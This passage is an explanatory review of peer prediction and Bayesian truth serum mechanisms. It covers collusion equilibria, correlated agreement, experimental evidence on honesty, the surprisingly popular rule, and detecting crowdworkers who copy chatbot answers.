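A worse problem is that Ines and Omar can score higher by both saying "good" about every paper without reading any. The outcome to which the organiser gave a probability of 0.68 then always happens, so each of them scores ln 0.68 = −0.386, compared with −0.627 for honest reviewing. Neither gains by switching to "bad" alone, so this is an equilibrium. It is called *uninformative agreement*, a stable outcome in which everyone gives the same answer whatever their evidence.

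A different scoring formula won't help. Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that with two people, one task and two possible answers, every payment rule that makes honesty an equilibrium, and asks people only for their answers, also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. For Ines and Omar the proof takes a few lines. Let Ines receive a when both say "good", d when both say "bad", b when only she says "good" and c when only Omar does. Honesty has to be her best choice after either impression, so

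0.68a + 0.32b > 0.68c + 0.32d, and 0.68d + 0.32c > 0.68b + 0.32a.

Adding these gives a + d > b + c. Two honest reviewers earn 0.34(a + d) + 0.16(b + c) on average, which is therefore less than (a + d)/2. So at least one of a and d is larger than the honest average, and the pair can collect it every time if both always give the answer that earns it.

Miller and colleagues knew that raters could collude and proposed some defences. The organiser can pick each rater's peer at random after the reports are in, or call in an outside expert when the pattern of ratings looks suspicious. The organiser can also fund each rater's payment from another rater's, so that the total is fixed and the group can't gain by colluding. This last defence seems weak against laziness, because honest reviewers, who have to read the papers, then earn the same average payment as lazy ones who don't, which is zero.

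*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a later modification by Kong and colleagues that gives the honest equilibrium a strictly higher reward than any other. But the organiser must still know the full prior. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) say in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* that the method also needs many people to report on the same item.

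According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), an organiser can avoid needing the prior in two ways, by giving people many similar tasks or by asking them directly what they expect others to say.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

If Ines and Omar rate only one paper, the organiser can't tell whether they agree because they both read it or because they both always say "good". If they rate several, the organiser can check whether their ratings match more often when they rate the same paper than when Ines's rating of one paper is compared with Omar's rating of another. They will if both have read the papers, but if both always say "good", their ratings will match equally often in either case.

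Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, turned this into a payment rule. In its simplest form, Ines gets 1 if she and Omar agree on a paper they both reviewed, and loses 1 if her answer on a second paper matches his answer on a third. The reviewers don't know which papers will be used for the reward and which for the penalty.

If both are honest, they agree on the shared paper with probability 0.68 and across different papers with probability 0.50, so each expects 0.18. If both always say "good", they gain 1 and lose 1, for a total of 0. The table compares this rule with the earlier ones, showing what Ines expects per shared paper:

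| Behaviour | 1 for agreement | Peer prediction, log score | Agreement minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.68 | −0.627 | 0.18 |
| Ines reports the opposite of what she thinks, Omar is honest | 0.32 | −0.898 | −0.18 |
| Ines says "good" without reading, Omar is honest | 0.50 | −0.763 | 0 |
| Both always say "good" | 1.00 | −0.386 | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they think | 0.68 | −0.627 | 0.18 |
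| Both say "good" if the paper is long | 1.00 | −0.386 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that effort and honesty are an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays anyone more, even if people differ in ability and change their strategy from task to task. The organiser doesn't need to know the prior or anyone's accuracy. In the fifth row, two people who both swap the labels do equally well, but they would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that effort and honesty become essentially the only equilibrium if each task has some chance, however small, of having a trusted reviewer who is honest and right more than half the time, even if the organiser doesn't know who that reviewer is.

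The expected reward for honesty is small when most items are alike. If a fraction π of papers are good and each reviewer is right with probability r, an honest reviewer's expected reward is 2(2r − 1)²π(1 − π). With 80% accuracy, this is 0.18 when half the papers are good but only 0.034 when 95% are. The organiser can multiply the payments, but content moderators who look for one abusive post in a thousand would need enormous multipliers, and their pay would then depend mostly on luck.

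The last row of the table shows a more serious objection. The method rewards any correlation between people's answers beyond what chance would produce, whatever its source. Suppose half the papers are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. If Ines and Omar both say "good" about the long papers and "bad" about the short ones, they always agree on a shared paper and agree half the time across papers, so each earns 0.50, nearly three times the honest payment. Shnayder and colleagues attribute this objection to Gao and colleagues, who suggested checking some of the reports against ground truth, which a later section covers. Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof is still correct, because in their model the only way to learn anything about an item is to make an honest effort. But real items have lengths, authors and formatting, and reviewers can use these to give matching answers with little effort.

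### More than two possible answers

The payment rule can pay more for dishonest answers than for honest ones when some answers resemble each other. Suppose two people label photos of apes, monkeys and leopards. Each says "ape" for 25% of photos, "monkey" for 25% and "leopard" for 50%. They give the same label to 74% of photos, and for another 18%, one says "ape" and the other "monkey". Their labels for different photos match 37.5% of the time, so honest labellers earn 0.74 − 0.375 = 0.365. If both instead say "monkey" whenever they think a photo shows an ape, they agree on 92% of photos and their labels for different photos match 50% of the time, so they earn 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42.

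Shnayder and colleagues found that Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works with three or more possible answers if one person's answer makes every different answer less likely from a peer. They checked this condition on 325,523 grades students had given each other on 104 questions in large online courses. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and none of those with more. It often fails because similar grades tend to go together. If one student thinks an essay deserves 2 out of 5, the next student is more likely than usual to give it a 3, as well as more likely to give it a 2. Shnayder and colleagues had to assume that the students graded honestly, but honest grades would probably show the same pattern.

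Their solution, the *correlated agreement* mechanism, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers i and j, define

Δ(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

where P(i, j) is the probability that two people looking at the same item see i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the overall rates of the two answers. The organiser counts i and j as a match whenever Δ is positive. In the photo example, Δ for "ape" and "monkey" is 0.09 − 0.0625, so they match. Honest labellers now earn 0.42 and can't do better by merging the two labels.

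They can't do worse by merging them either, so the payments don't stop them from calling every ape a monkey. Shnayder and colleagues therefore claim only *informed truthfulness*, which means that no strategy pays more than honesty and answering without looking always pays less. The result is usually better with grades from 1 to 5, because a 1 matches 1s and 2s while a 2 also matches 3s, so confusing the two lowers the expected payment. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for strict truthfulness, which is that no two answers have the same set of matches. About half of the 104 questions met it.

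The organiser has to know which answers are positively correlated, but not how strongly. With enough tasks, the organiser can estimate which answers these are from the reports, using half of the tasks to decide what counts as a match in the other half. Among more recent mechanisms, Frongillo and Waggoner single out Kong's, which gives the strongest known guarantee of honesty with a fixed number of questions. It pays people according to the determinant of the table of their joint answers, which is zero if either person ignores the item when answering.

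### The Bayesian truth serum

Many surveys ask a question only once, so there are no other tasks to compare it with. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed a method for these cases in 2004 and called it the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The method then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, define an answer's information score as

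ln(actual share / geometric mean of predicted shares).

The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product, so if two people predict 10% and 40%, it is 20%.

Weaver and Prelec's example question is whether you have ever exaggerated the deductions on your tax return. Suppose 30% of people say yes but everyone predicted 20%. "Yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405, and "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134.

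Respondents also receive a score for their predictions. For each answer, the organiser multiplies its actual share by ln(predicted share / actual share), then adds up the results. The score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other. Everyone who predicted 20% gets 0.30 ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.70 ln(0.80/0.70) = −0.028. Adding the two scores gives 0.377 for each person who said yes and −0.162 for each person who said no. Summed over all respondents, these come to zero, apart from rounding. They always do when the two scores have equal weight, so respondents compete for a fixed total.

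An honest person has reason to expect their own answer to be surprisingly common. For example, someone who has exaggerated their deductions might think that 40% of people have done the same, and that people who haven't would guess a lower figure, perhaps 20%. They would therefore expect the group's average prediction to fall between 20% and 40%, below what they believe is the real figure. So they expect "yes" to be more common than the group predicts, even though they think most people will say no. By the same reasoning, someone who has never exaggerated expects "no" to be more common than predicted.

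The same reasoning works for Ines if a large crowd reviews the paper along with her. Everyone who thinks the paper is good predicts that 68% will say so, and everyone else predicts 32%. If the paper is good, 80% of the crowd say "good", the geometric mean of the predictions is 0.585, and "good" scores 0.313. If the paper is bad, only 20% say "good", the geometric mean is 0.372, and "good" scores −0.621. Ines thinks the paper is good and is right with probability 0.8, so she expects 0.13 from saying "good" and −0.43 from saying "bad". The organiser doesn't need to know the prior or anyone's accuracy, because the predictions supply that information.

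The argument depends on people treating their own view as evidence about other people's, and there is plenty of evidence that they do. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment by Ross, Greene and House, who asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would agree. Psychologists first described this as a bias, the "false consensus" effect, but Robyn Dawes argued that it is a reasonable inference from a sample of one.

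This may not hold for every question. For example, honest taxpayers may think 40% of people exaggerate their deductions, while those who exaggerate think only 20% do. If asked whether they do, the exaggerators will expect "yes" to be surprisingly uncommon and will do better by saying "no".

Prelec's theorem rules this out by assuming that everyone starts from a common prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, so people who give the same answer should make the same predictions. It also assumes that the sample is large enough for no single respondent to affect the totals, and that everyone expects the others to be honest. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys satisfy all these assumptions. They think a prior belief independent of one's own opinion probably has little psychological reality, and they note that like-minded people make quite different predictions in practice. A later section covers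 how people respond to these scores in experiments.

The scoring doesn't completely rule out uninformative agreement either. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone will, their information and prediction scores are both zero. Honest respondents have positive information scores on average, but with equal weights their prediction scores cancel these out exactly, so their total also averages zero. An organiser can make the honest group score higher by giving the prediction scores less weight.

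### Small groups

Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, show that the original method can reward dishonest answers when there are few people. In their example, three people share a prior, and someone who has had a good experience believes there is a 0.76 probability that another person has had one too. If the other two are honest, that person expects a total score of −0.45 for reporting the good experience and 0.30 for denying it.

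With three people, the organiser calculates the "actual share" from only one other person's answer, and smooths it to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. The share of good experiences can then only be one third or two thirds. Even if the other person also had a good experience, the share is two thirds, which is below the 0.76 that person predicted, so the honest answer appears rarer than expected. Adding people would solve the problem, but the number needed depends on the prior, which the organiser doesn't know.

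Witkowski and Parkes designed a version for yes/no questions that works with three or more people. Suppose Ines, Omar and a third reviewer, Petra, judge the same paper and predict how likely another reviewer is to call it good. To score Ines's answer, the organiser starts from Omar's prediction and moves it up if she said "good" or down if she said "bad". The move equals the distance from Omar's prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The organiser then uses the quadratic rule to score the adjusted prediction as a forecast of Petra's answer. Ines also gets a quadratic score for her own prediction of Petra's answer.

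Suppose Omar thinks the paper is good and predicts 0.68. Ines's answer will move this to either 1.00 or 0.36. If she also thinks the paper is good, her belief about Petra, given Omar's view, is 0.76, which is closer to 1.00. If she thinks it is bad, the two impressions cancel out and her belief is 0.50, which is closer to 0.36. Under the quadratic rule, but not the log score, the forecast closest to a person's belief always has the best expected score, so Ines should be honest either way.

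Here too, everyone can agree to say "good" and predict 1. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that this earns the highest score the method can give, while honest people may get less. For groups of at least four, Witkowski and Parkes propose leaving out one person at random and giving that person whatever remains of a fixed budget. No equilibrium can then give the group more than honesty does, though agreeing to say "good" still takes less effort than forming an honest opinion.

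Another method drops the assumption that people share a prior by collecting a prediction from each person both before and after they see the item. This suits product reviews but not opinion polls, where people arrive with their opinions already formed. According to Frongillo and Waggoner, newer mechanisms by Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) and by Prelec (2021) need only three people and one question each, and reward honest answers more than uninformative ones.

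*Choice-matching*, which Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues published in 2019, is easier to explain to respondents. Everyone answers the question and makes a prediction that the organiser can score, such as how others will answer. Part of each person's pay depends on their own prediction, and the rest on the average score of the other people who gave the same answer. If Ines thinks the paper is good, she puts the probability that another reviewer will say "good" at 0.68. She knows that reviewers who answer "good" will also predict 0.68, and that those who answer "bad" will predict 0.32. She therefore expects a Brier penalty of 0.22 for the first group and 0.35 for the second, so she should answer "good". This works only if people who share a view make similar predictions and people with different views make different ones.

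### Honest answers can be false

All these methods reward people for reporting what they believe or observed, even if it is wrong. Weaver and Prelec compare the truth serum to a school exam. Two students with different answers can't both be right, but each does best by writing down the answer they believe. An honest answer can still score low, and a high score doesn't show that an answer is right.

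Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment formula, honest reviewers expect to earn 2(2r − 1)²π(1 − π) per paper. Because 2r − 1 is squared, r = 0.8 and r = 0.2 give the same result. Reviewers who are wrong about 80% of papers, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken test for a good one, agree with each other just as often as reviewers who are right about 80%. Both groups earn 0.18 per paper for being honest, and the organiser can't tell from their answers which group is which. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that everyone who makes an effort is right at least half the time. They suggest that organisers ensure this by first testing people on tasks with known answers, which reintroduces some ground truth.

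Collecting more honest answers doesn't help if most of them are wrong. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. That figure falls to about 10% if each reviewer is right only 20% of the time, but the organiser pays them the same amount.

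## Do peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum work on real people?

Bayesian truth serum has made people more honest in several experiments, mostly ones where they had something to gain by lying. It is less clear whether the scoring formula caused this, because the experimenters rarely told people what the formula was. In a peer prediction experiment where players could see exactly how they were paid, many learned to ignore their evidence and agree with each other.

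### Claiming to know things that don't exist

To test honesty, an experimenter needs questions that seem private to the respondent but have answers the experimenter knows. Weaver and Prelec gave people lists of names, products and technical terms and asked which they recognised. A third of the items were made up, so anyone who claimed to know one was lying, careless or mistaken.

Their first experiment had 133 participants and 72 items. In the truth serum group, the third of people with the highest scores won $25 each. In the control group, a random third won $25, and the instructions simply asked everyone to be honest. Some people in each group also had a reason to lie, because they earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. A second experiment, with 117 students, raised this to 25 cents and showed people their earnings after each item. These are the shares of items that people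 claimed to recognise:

| Group | Real items, first experiment | Invented items, first experiment | Real items, second experiment | Invented items, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 58% | 20% | 58% | 24% |
| Control, paid per claim | 71% | 42% | 77% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 57% | 14% | 54% | 13% |
| Truth serum, paid per claim | 57% | 14% | 56% | 16% |

Paying for claims more than doubled false recognition in the control groups but hardly changed it under the truth serum. Recognition of real items barely fell, so people weren't just becoming reluctant to claim anything. Many people still claimed to know a few of the invented items. In the second experiment, 54% of the truth serum group claimed to know the language term "interjunction", and 43% the film *Sister Act 3: Soul Remedy*. Most of these people had probably confused them with something real, which a reward for honesty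 can't correct.

The participants knew only that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards truthful answers, and that the journal *Science* had published it. They may have answered honestly because they believed this, regardless of how the formula paid them. So Weaver and Prelec ran a third experiment, telling 27 people that their pay depended on their own and earlier participants' answers, and saying nothing about honesty. These people claimed to know 19% of the invented items over the whole survey. By the last quarter, they claimed fewer than the earlier control group had at the same stage.

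This is the best evidence that people can learn to be honest from the payments alone. But 27 is a small number, and the scores were fixed in advance, using answers from the second experiment's truth serum group. The newcomers were in effect playing against people who had already been honest, so they could not settle on some other pattern together.

Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth, while paying everyone 15 cents per claim. People who had signed the oath claimed 52% of the invented items, against 21% under the truth serum. In another experiment, 114 people voted on whether each participant should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, an American funding agency. The share in favour was 44% when the vote was binding, 76% when it was hypothetical, and 47% when it was hypothetical but used the truth serum. The groups averaged fewer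 than 30 people, so the close match between 44% and 47% is partly luck. An earlier experiment by Barrage and Lee found that the truth serum reduced this kind of exaggeration but didn't eliminate it.

### Confessions, coins and dice

A 2012 survey tried the truth serum on a more embarrassing subject, asking American psychologists whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers couldn't pay people individually. As *Testing for Questionable Research Practices in a Meta-Analysis* explains, they instead gave more to the chosen charities of respondents who scored as more truthful.

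Among the 2,155 respondents, 1.7% of the truth serum group admitted falsifying data, against 0.6% of the control group. More of the truth serum group also admitted stopping data collection early because the hoped-for result had appeared (22.5% against 15.6%) and presenting an unexpected finding as if it had been predicted (35% against 27%). Only these last two differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of practices tested, and the groups barely differed on several other practices.

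Nobody knows the true rates, but the higher figures are probably closer to the truth, because few psychologists would falsely confess to misconduct to help a charity. But Fiedler and Schwarz, who ran their own version of the survey and got slightly lower figures, pointed out that the share of researchers who have ever done something doesn't measure how often it happens.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested the method on much larger groups in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. In one experiment, 3,854 people flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have averaged 50% tails, but the control group reported 43% and the truth serum group 47%. If nobody reported heads as tails, the control group misreported about 14% of its tails as heads, and the truth serum group about 6%.

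It's odd that this worked, because the theory behind the truth serum doesn't apply to coins. The theory assumes people can infer something about others' answers from their own, but one person's fair coin landing tails is no evidence about anyone else's coin. If everyone is honest and predicts 50%, both answers score zero, so the formula gives nobody a reason to report tails. People probably responded to the warning that an algorithm was checking their honesty, with a 50-cent bonus at stake for the top third.

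In a second experiment, 3,007 people rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. Some people in the truth serum groups could see each answer's current score when choosing, and others couldn't. Both groups reported more honest-looking rolls than the control group, but seeing the scores made no significant difference to the distribution of individual rolls. Frank and colleagues concede that the version with hidden scores may work only as a threat, and that the threat of an angry god might work as well. Paying some control groups more didn't make them more honest.

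In their third experiment, people chose their own pay, up to $1, for a short quiz. Fewer people asked for the full dollar under the truth serum, and this time showing the scores did change their choices. But the quiz has no known fair price, so it's unclear which group gave the most honest answers.

Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to separate the parts of the treatment. Besides receiving instructions about honesty, people in a truth serum survey usually have a chance to earn more and must predict other people's answers, and either of these could change what they say. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that the truth serum changed the answers to four of seven questions on subjects such as torture, free choice and determinism. The new study put the same questions to 706 people in Britain, divided into four groups:

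- ordinary pay
- ordinary pay plus a possible bonus for "quality" answers
- ordinary pay, with predictions alongside each question
- the full truth serum, with predictions alongside each question and a possible bonus.

The first two groups also made predictions, but only after they had finished answering. Schoenegger and Verheyen published their plan in advance, including a significance threshold of 0.007 to allow for seven comparisons. None of the seven questions showed a significant difference between the truth serum and ordinary pay, although one missed the threshold by less than 0.00001. The average difference was also smaller than in the original study. Extra money alone did not significantly change the answers to any question, but making predictions alongside the questions changed the answers to one.

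The study had too few participants to rule out small effects. It was also a different kind of test from the others. Someone who thinks torture is sometimes permissible has little reason to hide it from an anonymous survey that pays the same either way, so there may have been hardly any dishonesty to remove. If the answers had changed, there would have been no way to tell which set was more honest. The truth serum has succeeded most clearly where people have a definite motive to lie, and there is much less evidence for adding it routinely to opinion surveys.

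### Trick or treat

In these experiments people mostly answered on their own and didn't know the formula. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), by contrast, players knew all the odds and the payment rule, and played repeatedly with the same partners.

In the game's Halloween story, a group of children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the candies at type A and 70% at type B, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, so he pays each child by comparing their claim with the other children's. Each child represents a player, the candy is the player's signal, and the clown is the organiser.

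In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. A player whose claim matched another player's earned $1.50 for M&M's or $1.20 for gummy bears, while a mismatch paid 10 or 30 cents. Honest players could expect 91 cents a round. The players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of past claims. The share of groups in which all the players were following a strategy of always claiming M&M's rose from 8% in the first round to about 46% by the end. No more than 5% of the groups settled on honesty.

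Gao and colleagues then changed the payments to discourage this:

- When both kinds of match paid $1.50, 36% of the groups settled on gummy bears instead. Gummy bears are slightly more common overall, and some players said afterwards that this was why they chose them.
- With groups of four and a rule under which unanimous claims were no longer stable, fewer than 5% found another uninformative arrangement. But no group settled on honesty.
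- When unanimous claims paid only 15 cents and honesty could be expected to pay 50, fewer than 2% of the groups agreed on one candy. Again, no group settled on honesty, and players earned 57 cents on average.

Removing the reward for uninformative agreement didn't make players report honestly. Many seemed to experiment or answer almost at random. When Gao and colleagues instead paid 411 people a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds reported their candy truthfully in every round.

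The comparison is a little unfair to peer prediction. The flat-pay players played alone and couldn't see anyone else's claims, so they couldn't coordinate. The instructions also made clear that players could claim either candy, which may have made honesty seem like one strategy among others. Looking at a candy takes no effort, and Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be more useful when honest answers take real work, since people on flat pay then have little reason to do it. That seems plausible, but the work would also make it more tempting to agree on an answer without looking. Their experiment didn't test the later methods that subtract chance agreement across many tasks.

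Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020) call the experimental record mixed in *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which people colluded. Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, finds the evidence weak and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He thinks their complexity is a large part of the problem, because researchers can't explain most of them to their subjects, and he suggests trying simpler ones.

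But the Halloween players understood their game fairly well. About 79% of those who tried a quiz on the rules passed it, and many of them then used the rules to earn more by ignoring their candy. Weaver and Prelec warn that explaining the truth serum's formula could encourage people to game it. An organiser who keeps the formula secret relies on trust, which may not last if the same people answer many surveys and discuss them with each other.

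### When is the surprisingly popular answer right?

An organiser can also use the truth serum's data to choose an answer for the group. Under the *surprisingly popular* rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested in a 2017 *Nature* paper, the organiser picks the answer that more people give than the group predicted, even if a majority gives a different one.

Suppose a survey asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known, and 65% of people say yes. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% would say yes. Suppose respondents know both rates and initially think the two possibilities equally likely. By Bayes' rule, those who say yes should predict that 83% of people will say yes, and those who say no should predict 69%. The average prediction is 78%. Only 65% say yes, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

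Anyone unsure of the answer will predict that between 65% and 95% of people say yes. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 65% actually say yes, so the average prediction is too high; if it is, 95% do, so the average prediction is too low. Either way, the correct answer is more common than people predicted. The argument also works with other numbers, but it needs people to say yes more often when yes is true, and to have a reasonable idea of how the crowd would answer in each case.

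The second condition fails easily. A commenter on the rule, whpearson, asked how it would handle the question "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" Suppose 10% of people answer "yes". They know they are a minority and predict that 15% will answer "yes", while everyone else predicts 3%. The average prediction is 4.2%, which is below the actual 10%, so "yes" is surprisingly popular. The rule can't distinguish this minority from the people who know about Harrisburg, because both groups know that most people disagree with them, and the majority underestimates the size of both.

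The rule also doesn't help when most people unknowingly make the same mistake. If reviewers are right about only 20% of papers but believe they are right about 80%, 20% of them will call a good paper "good", though on average they predict that 39% will. The rule then declares the paper bad, as a majority vote would.

Weaver and Prelec knew which items in their recognition tests were real, so the tests give some indirect evidence on whether higher scores go with correct answers. In the truth serum group of their first experiment, claiming to recognise an invented item scored worse than denying it for 21 of the 24 invented items. In the second, people with higher total scores were better at telling real items from invented ones (correlation 0.69). One of the three lowest scorers claimed to know *The Deli*, a film never released in American cinemas, but not *The Big Lebowski*.

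The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Surprising Popularity* that the rule may stop working once people have something to gain from it. If people earn money by predicting what others will say, he says, they will look for the truth only when that is the easiest way to coordinate. Looking for the truth may well be the easiest way in a one-off survey of strangers, but in a daily survey people could repeat yesterday's answer, and a group seeking an advantage could change its answer each day based on a signal all its members had seen.

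Such a group could gain a lot under truth serum scoring. Suppose 20 people out of 100 secretly agree to name an obscure town as the capital. The other 80 predict that 2% of people will choose it, and the plotters predict 20%. Each plotter then gets an information score of 1.84, and the town is surprisingly popular. In the honest Pennsylvania example, the people who correctly said no got only 0.50.

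Hanson also thinks that if a few people knew from detailed legal history that the usual records named the wrong capital, they would do better to give the usual answer. A commenter replied that the minority's answer would be surprisingly popular, because the majority wouldn't expect it, while the majority's mistaken answer wouldn't be. This is a good reply for a survey that uses truth serum scores and whose respondents answer honestly, but it doesn't address groups that coordinate.

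The first recognition experiment suggests that the rule can fail even when people don't collude. Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who earned 10 cents per claim without the truth serum. In that group, claiming to know an invented item scored 0.23 on average, and denying it scored 0.08. The false answer was surprisingly popular because many people lied and few expected others to.

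Hanson suggests making coordination harder by questioning random people at unexpected times, isolating them and varying the wording. He still expects there to be demand for the rule as a way to produce safe, standard answers. To get true answers that most people reject, he would prefer something closer to a prediction market.

### When everyone asks the same chatbot

Workers can now give matching answers without colluding. If two of them paste their questions into the same chatbot, they will agree far more often than by chance, whether or not the chatbot is right. One study estimated that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used language models to cheat when summarising texts. Multiple-choice answers don't even have a writing style that could reveal this kind of cheating.

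Reviewers can match each other's answers by looking at a paper's length. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that any method that compares only people's reports, and doesn't know the statistics of the evidence in advance, will sometimes pay more for using such low-effort signals than for honest work. Chatbots create a new version of this problem because they supply a low-effort signal for almost any question.

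In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that the organiser ask a chatbot the same questions, sort the questions by the chatbot's answer, and subtract chance agreement separately within each group.

Suppose Ines and Omar are again each right about 80% of papers, half of which are good, and the chatbot is right about 70%, with all errors independent. If both reviewers copy the chatbot, they always agree on the same paper. But among the papers that the chatbot called good, they also agree across different papers, so the gain and the loss cancel. Their expected rewards, assuming the chatbot always gives everyone the same answer, are:

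| Behaviour | Agreement minus chance | The same, within groups sorted by the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| One is honest, one copies the chatbot | 0.12 | 0 |
| Both copy the chatbot | 0.50 | 0 |

Real chatbots vary from one run to the next, so the organiser's copy of the answers won't match the workers' exactly. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this matters using five language models, including GPT-4, and two collections of human judgments. One had 3,459 social media comments that workers had labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic, and the other had 10,461 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers. Even after sorting, separate runs of the same model agreed with each other more than expected by chance. But human workers agreed with each other even more, provided the organiser used the same model as the cheats.

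That is enough to catch people who copy a chatbot on some or all questions. It doesn't cover people who do the work and then blend their own answers with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues think catching every such strategy might require checking many answers against ground truth.

Since the datasets don't record who cheated, they created cheats by replacing up to 20% of the workers with GPT-4's answers, and others with workers who answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. They then measured how often a randomly chosen original worker would outscore a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

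| Judgments | Simple agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, sorted by the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred chatbot answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The correction makes little difference to the first three but a large difference to the last. It also makes bad failures rarer. In the chatbot comparisons, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or lower in the worst tenth of trials, which means it ranked cheats above real workers. For the corrected version, that cutoff was 0.77. With the chatbot's answers to only half the questions, the organiser could usually still beat the uncorrected method.

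The cheats in these results were simulated, some of the "honest" workers may already have been cheating, and the organiser knew which model the cheats used. When the organiser used a different model, the cheats' chatbot answers often kept much more of their correlation with human answers. A worker who can choose between chatbots could exploit that.

A more accurate chatbot also reduces what honest workers can earn. In the example with Ines and Omar, raising the chatbot's accuracy from 70% to 95% cuts their honest reward from 0.15 to 0.03, because their reviews add little once the organiser knows the chatbot's answer. The organiser could then just use the chatbot for questions of fact, but would still need people for questions about their own opinions. To make honest answers to those questions worth the effort, the organiser will have to pay much more per point.

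## Can other people's forecasts stand in for the outcome?

An organiser who collects probabilities from hundreds of people may want to know whose forecasts are best long before the outcomes are known. One option is to score each person against an estimate built from everyone's forecasts. Another is to score them against a single peer's answer and correct for that peer's errors. A third is to run a market that scores earlier forecasts against the last one.

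### Scoring against an estimate

*Proxy scoring* replaces the outcome with an estimate of the event's probability, called a proxy. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) shows that forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that individual estimates may be wrong but on average equal the true probability.

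Let p be the forecast, θ the true probability and x the proxy. Under squared error, the expected penalties are

- against the event: (p − θ)² + θ(1 − θ)
- against the proxy: (p − θ)² + Var(x).

The second term in each line doesn't depend on the forecast, so replacing the event with the proxy changes every forecast's expected penalty on a question by the same amount. Suppose θ is 0.7 and the proxy is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. A forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 against the event and 0.01 against the proxy. For a forecast of 0.8, both penalties are 0.01 higher, at 0.22 and 0.02.

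The obvious proxy is the average forecast, but it is often too cautious. Ines and Omar, who each think a paper is good, both put the probability that a third reviewer will agree at 0.68. Someone who knew both of their impressions would say 0.76. To allow for this, an organiser can *extremise* the average m, pushing it away from 0.5 with the formula

mᵃ / (mᵃ + (1 − m)ᵃ).

Setting a to 1.56 turns 0.68 into 0.76. If Ines and Omar had both relied on the same piece of evidence, the right value of a would be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. The right value depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which the organiser has to guess or learn from past questions.

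Witkowski and colleagues used a value of 2, which had worked best in earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament on world politics. Their test data were 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions, such as whether Angela Merkel would win Germany's next election. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters, they used either outcomes or the proxy to pick the better one on 30 questions, then checked whether that person also did better against real outcomes on 30 other questions. The person picked did better 71% of the time when the choice was based on outcomes and 65% when it was based on the proxy. After allowing for the noise in judging skill from 30 outcomes, they estimate that outcomes identify the better forecaster 82% of the time and the proxy 73%. When picks were based on four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes, presumably because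 it depends less on luck.

That is an impressive result for a method that needs no outcomes, but the tournament had scored these people on real events, so they had good reason to be honest. If an organiser paid them based on their proxy scores instead, they could all forecast 1 on every question. The extremised average would then be 1, and nobody would receive a penalty.

The crowd's estimate can also be a biased proxy for the outcome when it is used to score the people who know most. Someone who knows more than the crowd gets the best expected score by reporting the estimate she expects from it instead of her own probability, as she would with a judge who lacks her evidence.

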